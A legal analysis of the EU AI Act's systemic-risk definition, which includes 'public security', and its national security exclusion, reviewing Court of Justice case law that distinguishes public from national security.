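# Public security and the national security exclusion in the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk

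## What do the AI Act's two security provisions say?

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for products that use AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the large models that many of those products run on, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, but the Council and the Parliament added one, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

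Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines "systemic risk", the kind of risk that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce, and the definition includes negative effects on "public security". Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect the Member States' powers over national security, and it does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

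The two provisions are easy to reconcile as long as public security and national security are different things, but in practice they can be hard to tell apart. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include models that enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, or large and sophisticated cyberattacks. Most governments would treat either as a matter of national security. The Act does little to distinguish the two terms directly, since the 68 definitions in *Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online text, cover neither.

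### Systems, models and systemic risk

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. For example, a chatbot is a system built on a model, the trained network that produces its answers.

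The Act's duties for AI systems depend mostly on how the systems are used. For example, software that ranks job applicants is subject to heavier duties than software that filters spam. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act classifies such models by what they can do.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider". This is the company, person or public body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges money. The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

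Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on any of five interests, which are public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model to the products companies build on it and then to the people who use them.

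The definition covers large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced models. Reasonably foreseeable effects are enough, even if no actual harm has occurred. The definition lists public security as one of five items, without explaining it.

"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

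A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing to the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act, and it can update the threshold as technology changes.

The capability test and the 10^25 figure determine which providers have the extra duties, while the definition in Article 3(65) determines which dangers those providers must look for. The meaning of "public security" matters in that definition because a narrow meaning would let a provider leave some threats out of its assessment, at least where no other item in the list of five covers them.

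### What providers of the most capable models must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, but only if the model poses no systemic risk.

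Article 55 adds four groups of duties for models with systemic risk. The text, as it stands in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires a provider to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, whether these arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
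- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures, and inform national authorities where appropriate;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

None of the four mentions public security, but the first two cover it by referring to "systemic risks". The other two apply to every model in the class, whether or not a particular danger fits the definition of systemic risk.

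The AI Office, which receives the incident reports, is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It has no separate legal identity, since the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

Article 55 leaves many details open, including how much testing is enough. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) supplies many of them. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers subject to Article 55. The Code is voluntary. A provider may rely on it to show compliance, but a provider that does not must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

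A harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would carry more legal weight than the Code. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means it is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code gives no such presumption. No standard for models is close, as the European Parliament's researchers found in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested one.

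### What the exclusion covers

Under the first of Article 2(3)'s three sentences, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and may not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security". This holds whatever type of body a state entrusts with the task, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

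The second sentence excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as anyone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third also excludes systems that are not placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for those purposes.

The first sentence therefore protects a power of the states, while the other two exempt particular systems because of their purpose. The Commission's public guidance is less precise, describing the excluded systems as "exclusively designed" for such purposes. Under the article, the exclusion depends on the purpose for which someone sells or uses a system, so software designed for a hospital can fall under it when an army uses the software. The second and third sentences also mention only AI systems, not models, although other paragraphs of the same article mention both.

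The exclusion is based on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties. The article obliges the Union to respect the essential functions of its Member States, including ensuring territorial integrity, maintaining law and order, and safeguarding national security. Under the same article, national security in particular remains the sole responsibility of each Member State.

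The legislature gave its reasons for the exclusion in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion for national security by citing Article 4(2), the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern it. For military and defence systems, it adds that public international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

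### Why a market law deals with security at all

The EU can legislate only where its Treaties give it the power. The AI Act names two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) as its basis. Article 16, on personal data, supports the Act's restrictions on police use of biometric AI. Nearly everything else, including the chapter on models, rests on Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market functions properly. The Commission argues that differing national rules on AI could fragment that market.

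This probably explains why Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to have "a significant impact on the Union market", which seems a strange way to describe help with a nerve-agent attack. The EU has no general power to protect people from attack, so it adopted the Act under its power to regulate products that companies sell across borders, and it can require those products to be safe. Product law of this kind often protects the public against serious harm, and Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals on health and safety.

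Article 114, the Act's legal basis, lets the EU impose safety duties on a company that sells an AI model, even when the danger is grave. But Article 4(2) TEU stops the EU from taking over the protection of the state. A rule that makes a company test whether its model could help with weapons looks like a safety duty, but it concerns a subject that governments regard as their own.

### How the Court would read the two provisions

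The Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court) has final authority to interpret the Act, and Commission guidance does not bind it. Under its settled method, stated in *Merck*, a 1983 customs case, the Court must consider a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the rules to which it belongs. The Court also normally gives a term in EU law one meaning throughout the Union, unless the law refers to national law for the definition. A Member State therefore could not simply apply its domestic concept of "public security" to Article 3(65).

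The AI Act does not define "public security", so the term is read with the meaning it already has in EU law from its long use in the Treaties and the case law.

Elsewhere in the Act, Article 3(46) defines "law enforcement" to include preventing threats to public security, which links public security to ordinary police work. Under Recital 24, a system built for an excluded purpose falls under the Act if it is then used for other purposes, and the recital gives "law enforcement or public security purposes" as examples. At least in that recital, then, the legislature treated public security and national security as different things.

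*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, gives the usual view that recitals have no binding force alone, but courts use them to interpret the articles. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that a recital cannot justify a reading clearly contrary to the wording of the article. Recital 24 can therefore help clarify an unclear phrase in Article 2(3), but it cannot add an exception that the article lacks.

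The Act's purpose is harder to use, because Article 1 states several. The Act aims to improve the internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, support innovation, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. Public security is not in that list, though "safety" is. The omission seems to give a provider's lawyer only a weak argument that security was a minor concern, because the legislature wrote public security into the definition on which the main duties of Article 55 depend.

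### Dates and the amendments of 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its opening chapter, which contains both the definitions and the exclusion, has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on providers of models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties on models. Its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, began on 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

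The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for models or either of the security provisions. The official text on EUR-Lex shows that it replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13. In Article 3, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions of smaller companies. Article 55 is also unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps the original wording of the exclusion.

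Two of the amendments affect how the rules on models work. The AI Office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so a single authority oversees both a company's chatbot and the model it runs on. Exceptions include certain systems that law enforcement authorities provide.

The other amendment concerns codes of practice. The Commission must now assess whether they cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its view of their adequacy. In its assessment, it must take the utmost account of the opinion of the Board, a body of Member State representatives. The original Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to approve a code formally and give it general validity throughout the Union. The new version removes that power, which was the clearest way the Code could have become more than a voluntary means of showing compliance.

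## What does "public security" mean in the EU Treaties and case law?

In EU law, public security covers both the internal and the external security of a Member State. The Court has applied the term to an interruption of oil supplies, to the export of an oven that might have helped Libya build missiles, and to organised drug dealing. The Treaties do not define the term, so its meaning comes mainly from judgments the Court gave between 1984 and 2012 in disputes over trade, investment and the expulsion of foreign residents. None of those disputes was about what a company must check before selling a product, so they do not settle whether the AI Act uses the term in the same sense.

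### A defence for Member States

The EU's internal market depends on four freedoms, which let goods, persons, services and capital move between Member States. The TFEU bars the states from restricting these freedoms but lists grounds for exceptions, called derogations. Public security is a ground for derogating from all four, as Koutrakos points out in *Public Security Exceptions and EU Free Movement Law*. It appears in Article 36 for goods, Article 45(3) for workers, Article 52 for people and companies that set up business in another Member State, and Article 65 for capital. Article 62 extends Article 52 to services.

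The term always appears alongside other grounds, such as public health and public policy. Public policy is the ground most easily confused with public security, but it is usually broader because it can also cover ordinary criminal law.

A government uses the public security derogation as a defence. Typically a trader or resident challenges a national measure, a court finds that it restricts free movement, and the state must then show that public security justifies it. The measure remains subject to EU law throughout. *Article 52 [Special Provision on Public Policy, Public Security, or Public Health]*, a commentary on the TFEU, contrasts Article 51, which excludes certain activities from the freedom to set up a business, with Article 52, which can only justify a particular restriction. Public security differs in this respect from national security, which Article 4(2) TEU leaves to each Member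 State.

### Oil supplies: *Campus Oil*

The leading case is *Campus Oil* (1984). A state-owned company had bought Ireland's only working oil refinery, at Whitegate, to stop it from closing. To keep it running, the government required importers of petroleum products to buy up to 35% of their needs from the refinery, at prices set by the government. These were typically higher than market prices, according to Huhta's *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law* (2023). Petroleum traders challenged the rule as a restriction on the free movement of goods.

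The Court agreed that the rule was a restriction, but held that public security could justify it. The Court reasoned that a modern country needs petroleum for more than its economy, because "its institutions, its essential public services and even the survival of its inhabitants" depend on it. An interruption of supplies could therefore endanger the country's existence.

The Court attached conditions to the use of Article 36. A state cannot rely on it if EU legislation already protects the interest in question. EU rules on oil stocks existed, but the Court found that they gave Ireland no unconditional assurance of supply in a crisis. The state's aim must also be more than economic. The Court accepted that Ireland's was, given how serious an interruption in oil supplies would be.

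The last condition was proportionality, which means that a measure may go no further than its aim requires. Ireland could require purchases only up to the minimum quantity without which essential public services and the survival of the population would be at risk. The quantity also could not exceed what the refinery needed to be ready for a crisis and to keep processing the crude oil Ireland had bought under long-term contracts.

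*Campus Oil* established that a failure in the supply of something the state and its population depend on can threaten public security, even if no enemy or criminal is involved.

### Strategic goods: *Richardt*, *Werner* and *Leifer*

The Court of Justice extended the concept of public security to external security in *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991). Richardt ran a French company that had agreed to sell a Soviet purchasing agency equipment for making bubble memory, an early form of computer memory. The shipment included a machine imported from the United States. After Aeroflot cancelled the shipment's flight from Paris to Moscow, Air France sent the goods by lorry to Luxembourg, to leave from there. Luxembourg's customs officers seized the machine in May 1985 because national law required a special licence for strategic goods in transit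 to the Soviet Union. Richardt argued that the standard EU transit document was a sufficient permit in every Member State.

The Court disagreed, holding that public security "covers both a Member State's internal security and its external security" and that goods that could serve strategic purposes may affect it. Luxembourg could therefore demand its own licence, even for goods only passing through.

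The Court was more doubtful about the penalty, because confiscating the machine could be disproportionate if sending it back to France would have been enough. The Court left that decision to the Luxembourg courts, which had to consider the nature of the goods, the circumstances of the breach and whether the trader had acted in good faith.

In the Court of Justice's *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), the danger was more remote. Werner, a German company, wanted to export a vacuum-induction oven, which melts and casts metal, to Libya, where it had earlier installed a repair shop with a foundry. The German authorities refused a licence. In 1991 they had introduced a special licensing rule for such ovens to keep them out of Libya's missile programme. The German court that heard the case suspected the government was more concerned with the country's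 reputation than with its security.

In *Werner*, the Court found it hard to draw a firm line between foreign policy and security policy. It observed that a state's security is closely linked to that of the international community, so the risk of a serious disturbance to foreign relations, or to the peaceful coexistence of nations, may affect the state's own security. After this judgment, a state can rely on public security even if the physical danger is in another part of the world.

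In *Werner*, the Court interpreted a derogation in an EU regulation on exports and gave "public security" the same breadth as in Article 36. It reasoned that a narrower meaning would have let states restrict trade with each other more than trade with the rest of the world. The Court has therefore applied the Treaty meaning to ordinary legislation, although for a reason specific to trade rules.

On the same day, the Court decided *Leifer*, a criminal case about exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. In a passage that Koutrakos quotes, it held that national authorities have "a certain degree of discretion" in deciding what public security requires. When an export threatens public security, a state may require the exporter to show that the goods are for civil use. It may also refuse a licence if the goods are objectively suitable for military use, taking account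 of circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country. *Leifer* thus lets a government restrict an export because of its possible military use, apparently without having to prove that the buyer intends that use.

### How serious the threat must be: *Église de scientologie*

In *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris and Scientology International Reserves Trust* (2000), the Court of Justice turned from the kinds of threat to their seriousness. French law required prior authorisation for any foreign investment that was "such as to represent a threat to public policy, public health or public security". An investor who heard nothing within a month could go ahead. Two Scientology organisations asked the prime minister to repeal the system and, when that failed, went to court.

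The Court began by reading the derogation strictly. States may determine what public security requires "in the light of their national needs", but they may not settle the scope of the term without control by the EU institutions. They can rely on the derogation only against a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of society's fundamental interests. They may not use it for purely economic ends, and anyone affected by a measure taken under it must have access to a legal remedy. The measure must also be necessary, so it is not allowed if a less restrictive one would achieve the same aim.

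Much of this was older law, since the threat test comes from 1970s cases on the expulsion of foreigners. The Court's new step was to apply all these conditions to a system for screening investments in advance. It accepted that such a system can be justified, because capital is difficult to identify and block once it has entered a country. But it rejected the French system, which required authorisation for investments that threatened public security without saying what counted as a threat, so investors could not know when they had to apply. The Court held that this imprecision breached legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell what the law requires of them.

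The test is still in use. Groussot and Petursson (2024), in *Public Security and Public Order in EU Law*, find it in recent free-movement judgments, including a 2020 judgment on Hungary's higher education rules and a 2023 judgment on security of supply.

### Organised crime: *Tsakouridis*

The Court of Justice gave its fullest account of public security in *Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010). Tsakouridis, a Greek citizen, was born and grew up in Germany, and worked for some time on Rhodes. In 2007, a court in Stuttgart convicted him on eight counts of dealing in substantial quantities of drugs as part of an organised group, and sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. The regional authorities then decided that he had lost his right to live in Germany, and told him that he could face expulsion.

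Directive 2004/38, which governs the residence rights of EU citizens, makes it harder to expel them the longer they have stayed. Once they have a right of permanent residence, normally after five years, the state needs "serious grounds of public policy or public security". After ten years, it needs "imperative grounds of public security", and public policy grounds are no longer enough. Whether Germany could expel Tsakouridis might therefore depend on the difference between public policy and public security.

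The first court to hear his case annulled the decision. In its view, public security concerned the existence of the state, its institutions and the survival of the population, and a drug dealer threatened none of these. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether the term was that narrow.

The Court answered by collecting its earlier decisions. It repeated that public security covers internal and external security, then listed the threats that may affect it:

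- **A threat to the functioning of institutions and essential public services.** This comes from *Campus Oil*. The threat is to their ability to work, so a state can invoke public security well before its existence is in doubt.
- **A threat to the survival of the population.** This also comes from *Campus Oil*, where the Court had in mind a country left without fuel.
- **The risk of a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations.** The Court took this from *Werner*. The wording requires only a risk, but the disturbance must be serious.
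- **A risk to military interests.** Here the Court relied on *Albore*, a judgment of 2000.

A reference to the armed forces does not by itself satisfy the last item. Koutrakos discusses two cases on women in the military. In one, the Court accepted a British rule that kept women out of the Royal Marines, a small force in which everyone had to be able to fight in the front line. In the other, it rejected a German rule that barred women from almost all military posts.

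The Court of Justice went beyond the list in *Tsakouridis* and held that public security can also include the fight against organised drug dealing. Such crime has large resources, often crosses borders, and could become intense enough to "directly threaten the calm and physical security of the population", or of a large part of it. This threshold is lower than a threat to the population's survival, so some serious crime falls within public security.

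The Court left the German courts to decide whether Tsakouridis himself posed such a threat. "Imperative grounds" require a particularly serious threat, and Germany could not infer one from the length of a prison sentence alone. The German courts had to consider his part in the crimes, the risk that he would reoffend, his ties to Germany and how expulsion would affect his rehabilitation. The state would need very good reasons to expel someone who had spent most or all of his childhood and youth in the country.

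### The list in EU legislation

The EU legislature later repeated the *Tsakouridis* list almost word for word in Regulation 2018/1807, on the free flow of non-personal data. The regulation prohibits national rules that require companies to keep data in a particular country, unless public security justifies them. Under recital 19, which refers to Article 52 TFEU and the Court's case law, public security covers internal and external security and requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The recital gives the four items from *Tsakouridis* as examples of such threats. It also adds public safety, in particular to help the authorities investigate and prosecute crime.

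This is good evidence that the legislature knows the Court's concept of public security and is willing to use it in a law about digital markets. But the parallel with the AI Act is incomplete, because public security is again a derogation in Regulation 2018/1807, and the recital explains when a state may restrict the movement of data.

### Crime within a family: *P.I.*

Eighteen months after *Tsakouridis*, the Court went further in *P.I.* (2012). The case concerned an Italian man who had lived in Germany all his adult life, long enough for the "imperative grounds" test to be at issue. A German court had imprisoned him for sexually abusing and raping his then partner's daughter, who was a child. Unlike Tsakouridis, he had acted alone and had no connection to organised crime.

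Koutrakos explains that the Court used EU law to judge how serious the crime was. Article 83(1) TFEU lists the sexual exploitation of children among the areas of particularly serious cross-border crime in which the EU may set common criminal rules. A 2011 EU directive treats such abuse as a serious violation of fundamental rights and sets minimum prison terms. The Court concluded that these offences can fall under imperative grounds of public security if they pose a particularly serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, one that might directly threaten the calm and physical security of the population. The Court again left the national court to decide whether they did.

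Since the judgment, the Court may accept a type of crime as a threat to public security if EU criminal law treats it as especially grave, even if the crime has nothing to do with the state's institutions. Article 83(1) also lists terrorism, arms trafficking and computer crime, so the same reasoning could apply to them.

### Who decides what counts

Public security is a concept of EU law, but Member States have some freedom in applying it. Groussot and Petursson trace this arrangement to *Van Duyn* (1974). Britain had refused entry to a Dutch woman because of her connection with the Church of Scientology, whose activities the British government considered socially harmful. The Court held that states could not determine the scope of public policy alone, but accepted that national authorities need some discretion because circumstances differ between countries and periods.

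Advocate General Mayras, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the Court before it rules, had argued in the same case that nobody could derive a common European concept of public security from the Treaties. If the Court had followed that view, the term could have meant something different in each Member State.

The Court of Justice has kept control over the meaning of public security even where legislation seems to leave it to Member States. Directive 2004/38 refers to imperative grounds of public security "as defined by Member States", but in *Tsakouridis* the Court still decided what the phrase could cover and which factors the German courts had to weigh.

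In practice, the Court sets the limits of "public security" and national authorities judge the danger in their own country. National courts then check the facts and the proportionality of the measure. Two states can therefore reach different results under the same definition. For example, a country that imports all its oil may be able to justify emergency measures that a large producer could not.

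The Court of Justice reads "public security" strictly because the term serves as an exception. In *Richardt*, it explained that Article 36 departs from a fundamental principle of the Treaty, so the article's scope must go no further than is necessary to protect the interests it names. This limits the states' power to restrict trade, but the Court has still accepted a fairly wide range of threats.

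### Has the Court stretched the term?

Critics have called *Campus Oil* protectionist because the Irish rule forced importers to support a national refinery, and Huhta considers the criticism justified. If a government can justify such a rule on public security grounds, it could try to defend many other favours to national industry in the same way.

The Court has rarely been so generous since. Greece also invoked its dependence on imported oil in two cases and lost both. In the second, decided in 2001, Greece let companies transfer their duty to store petroleum to Greek refineries, but only if they had bought petroleum from those refineries in the previous year. The Court found that this condition served an economic interest and that less restrictive measures would have protected supplies.

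Governments also rarely succeeded in defending "golden shares", which give a state special powers over a privatised company. In the energy cases that Huhta reviews, the Court of Justice upheld only Belgium's golden share in a gas company. Belgium could oppose certain strategic decisions after the company had taken them, within strict time limits, and only if they endangered energy policy. The courts could review any objection. The other governments also had a legitimate interest in secure supplies, but their powers went further than necessary.

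*Hidroelectrica* (2020) shows how demanding the Court has become. Romania's energy regulator fined Hidroelectrica, a state-controlled electricity producer, for selling directly into Hungary, because it interpreted national law as requiring producers to offer all their power on a central domestic market. The Court accepted that security of supply is a matter of public security and that the rule might help protect it. But traders could buy the same electricity in Romania and export it freely, so the restriction was inconsistent and failed the proportionality test. The Court added that securing the supply of electricity does not mean securing it "at the best price".

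Scholars differ on how much of *Campus Oil* still applies. Koutrakos read the judgment as suggesting that states have more leeway when their most vital interests are at stake, even if EU legislation already exists. Huhta argues that later judgments have superseded that reading and that the public security defence is now narrow, despite Europe's dependence on energy. The outcomes of the later cases support Huhta, but governments mostly lost because their measures were disproportionate or had economic aims. The Court has made the defence harder to use, but it has not much narrowed the concept of public security, and it never withdrew its view that a threat to energy supplies can be a threat to public security.

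Several scholars have argued that *P.I.* made "imperative grounds" too wide and weakened the directive's protection of long-term residents. Advocate General Bot had advised the Court against this result. The man had committed his crimes within a family, with no network behind him, and Bot did not think their abhorrence showed a danger to society. If any sufficiently terrible crime threatens public security, the term differs little from public policy, yet the directive allows expulsion after ten years' residence only on grounds of public security.

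Koutrakos also finds the blurring of the two terms troubling, but defends the outcome. The directive aims to integrate people into the society where they live, and crimes this serious work against that aim. A state must also meet strict conditions before it can expel anyone. It must examine the person's own conduct and circumstances, and under a 2013 judgment it must disclose at least the essence of its grounds, even when it keeps the evidence secret. National courts seem to take these conditions seriously. In 2012, the Court of Appeal in England and Wales relied on *Tsakouridis* to hold that a serious violent offence with an eight-year sentence did not amount to imperative grounds.

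This is a reasonable answer for expulsions, because a broad concept does less harm when the state must still justify each decision. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about meaning, because the safeguards limit what a state may do to a person without narrowing the term. A law that used "public security" for another purpose could adopt the broad meaning from *P.I.* without the safeguards that Koutrakos relies on.

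## How does EU law separate public security from national security?

EU law distinguishes public security from national security mainly by how serious and specific the threat is, because the interests they protect are nearly the same. The Court made this distinction in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a dispute about how much data on people's calls and internet use a government may order companies to keep. The Court ranked national security above public security, so a state may take more intrusive measures to protect national security. But a state that invokes national security must still comply with EU law in the fields that EU law regulates.

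### Which powers the Treaties reserve

Four Treaty articles protect the Member States' powers over security, and each uses its own terms.

Article 4(2) TEU, on which the AI Act's exclusion is based, is the most general provision. It lists several state functions but leaves only national security, which it does not define, to the "sole responsibility" of each Member State.

Article 72 TFEU protects the member states' responsibilities for law and order and "internal security". It applies only to the part of the TFEU on borders, asylum, immigration, and police and judicial cooperation. De Verdelhan (2024), in *Art. 72 TFEU as Seen by the Court of Justice of the EU*, describes the article as a permanent reminder to the EU institutions that, when they legislate on these subjects, they must leave the states a genuine possibility of keeping order and protecting internal security. The AI Act rests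 on other parts of the TFEU, so Article 72 does not apply to it directly, but the Court of Justice's rulings on the article show how the Court treats security clauses in general.

Under Article 346 TFEU, a state need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm the essential interests of its security. It may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material, but these measures may not distort competition in products that have no specifically military purpose.

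Article 347 TFEU covers emergencies such as war, a serious threat of war, or internal disturbances grave enough to affect law and order. It requires member states to consult each other so that one state's emergency measures do not disrupt the internal market.

None of the four articles mentions public security, but the free-movement derogations do. The Court nevertheless treats several of these provisions alike. Thym (2024), in *“Public Policy” as a Chameleonlike Concept*, notes that the Court has compared Article 72 both to the free-movement derogations and to Articles 346 and 347. Under each of these provisions, the state must give reasons for departing from EU law, and its own assessment is not final.

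### Why invoking security does not switch EU law off

Governments have often argued that a measure falls outside EU law because it concerns security. In *Commission v Italy* (2009), Italy had exempted imported equipment with both civil and military uses from customs duties that it owed to the EU budget. The Court held that the Treaties contain no "inherent general exception" for every measure taken for public security. If they did, EU law would no longer bind the states or apply uniformly.

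The Court applied this reasoning to secret evidence in *ZZ* (2013). Britain had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian nationality and would not tell him or his lawyer why. Judging the Charter's *Applicability*, a training exercise based on the case, sets out the authorities' argument that Article 4(2) TEU and Article 346 TFEU left state security to the Member States alone. The Court answered that "the mere fact that a decision concerns State security" cannot make EU law inapplicable. The man therefore had a right to an effective remedy under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the authorities had to tell him at least the essence of their grounds.

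*ZZ* also shows how loosely the terms can be used. The authorities applied both to the same suspicion about one man. They refused him entry on grounds of public security, the term in Directive 2004/38, and then defended their secrecy by invoking state security.

*Commission v Poland, Hungary and Czech Republic* (2020) involved a more direct challenge to EU legislation. In 2015, the Council decided to relocate asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other Member States. The three governments accepted few or none. They argued that some applicants might have links to terrorists or criminals, and that Article 72 gave national security powers precedence over EU legislation. They also argued that each state alone could judge what its security required.

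The Court rejected this argument too. As de Verdelhan explains, accepting it would have let a state ignore any law on which the other states had outvoted it. The relocation decisions already allowed a state to refuse a particular person who seemed dangerous, but the three governments wanted to refuse applicants in general. Article 72 might still justify a departure from EU legislation in exceptional circumstances, but according to Thym, the Court had not accepted such an argument in any migration case by 2024.

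Later in 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice (CJEU) cited both *ZZ* and the relocation judgment and expressly applied the rule to national security, holding that the purpose of protecting it "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Even the armed forces are not wholly exempt, since the Court held in a 2021 Slovenian case that EU working-time rules can apply to soldiers.

These judgments limit what a state can achieve by relying on the Treaties alone, but the EU legislature can still write an exclusion into a particular law, as it did in Article 2(3) of the AI Act. The judgments concern national measures in fields the EU had already regulated, so they do not give the EU power to run national security policy.

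### The ranking in *La Quadrature du Net*

*La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules on traffic and location data. Such data show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Directive 2002/58 protects the confidentiality of communications, but Article 15(1) lets states restrict that protection for certain purposes, including national security, public security and the fight against crime.

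In paragraph 135 of the judgment, the CJEU defined national security as a state's overriding interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise the country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The clearest cases are activities that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, and the Court gave terrorism as an example.

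In paragraph 136, the Court held that, in the light of Article 4(2) TEU, national security is more important than the other aims in Article 15(1), including public security and the fight against serious crime. It can therefore justify more serious interference with fundamental rights. The Court said that threats to national security differ in their "nature and particular seriousness" from the general risk of tensions or disturbances that affect public security.

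The ranking determined how much data a state could order companies to keep. Normally, the people whose data a company keeps must have a connection to the danger the government wants to prevent. When an order covers every user, that connection is not obvious, since almost all of them are innocent. However, the Court held in paragraph 137 that a sufficiently serious threat to national security can itself establish the connection.

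A state may therefore order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, but only if it has solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, although the state can renew it if the threat continues. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

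For serious crime and serious threats to public security, a state cannot order companies to keep all of this data. It still has four narrower options, which the CJEU (2022) listed again in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*:

- targeted retention, limited to certain groups of people or certain places;
- retention of the internet addresses from which all users connect, for a limited time;
- retention of all users' civil identity, such as the name of the person who bought a SIM card;
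- a "quick freeze", in which a company must preserve data that it already holds.

The classification thus determined whose contacts and movements a government could have on record. For a threat to national security, the record could cover the whole population, but for a threat to public security, even a serious one, the government had to select the people or places in advance.

The Court was deciding how intrusive a national measure could be. It did not have to decide which dangers the EU may address through product rules, so the ranking does not by itself show that a danger grave enough to threaten national security is outside the EU's powers.

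### Why serious crime is not enough

The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-140/20 Commissioner of An Garda Síochána and others* (2022) addressed the boundary between public security and national security in a murder case. An Irish court had sentenced a man, G.D., to life imprisonment in March 2015 for killing a woman. On appeal, he objected to the use of traffic and location data as evidence because Irish law had required companies to keep such data about everyone.

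The CJEU rejected the European Commission's proposal, made at the hearing, to treat particularly serious crime in the same way as a threat to national security. A threat to national security must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, and "sufficiently concrete circumstances" must have arisen to justify keeping everyone's data. The Court contrasted such a threat with the "general and permanent risk" of serious crime, or of disturbances that affect public security. Treating the two alike would create an "intermediate category" between national and public security, and states could then use their strongest powers against ordinary dangers.

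The Court also held that even if companies had lawfully kept the data for national security, that did not make it lawful to keep them for fighting crime.

After this judgment, a crime does not become a matter of national security just because it is very serious. Organised drug dealing can threaten public security, as the Court held in *Tsakouridis*, but a government cannot use it to justify keeping everyone's data. Terrorism is also a crime, so the deciding factor must be the damage that an activity can do to the state or to society as a whole. It is less clear how the Court would treat a criminal gang powerful enough to take over a country's ports or intimidate its judges. The definition in paragraph 135 seems wide enough to cover such a gang, but *An Garda Síochána* suggests that the Court would require strong evidence.

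### Similar interests, different threats

The table compares the definition from *La Quadrature du Net* with the free-movement concept of public security.

| Subject | National security | Public security |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Its essential functions, and its constitutional and political structures | The functioning of its institutions and essential public services |
| The population | Direct threats to the population or to society | The population's survival, and its calm and physical security |
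| The economy | Serious destabilisation of economic structures | Interruptions in vital supplies, such as oil or electricity, but no purely economic aims |
| Society | Its fundamental interests | A genuine and sufficiently serious threat to one of its fundamental interests |
| External affairs | No separate mention in the definition | Serious disturbance to foreign relations or peaceful coexistence, and risks to military interests |

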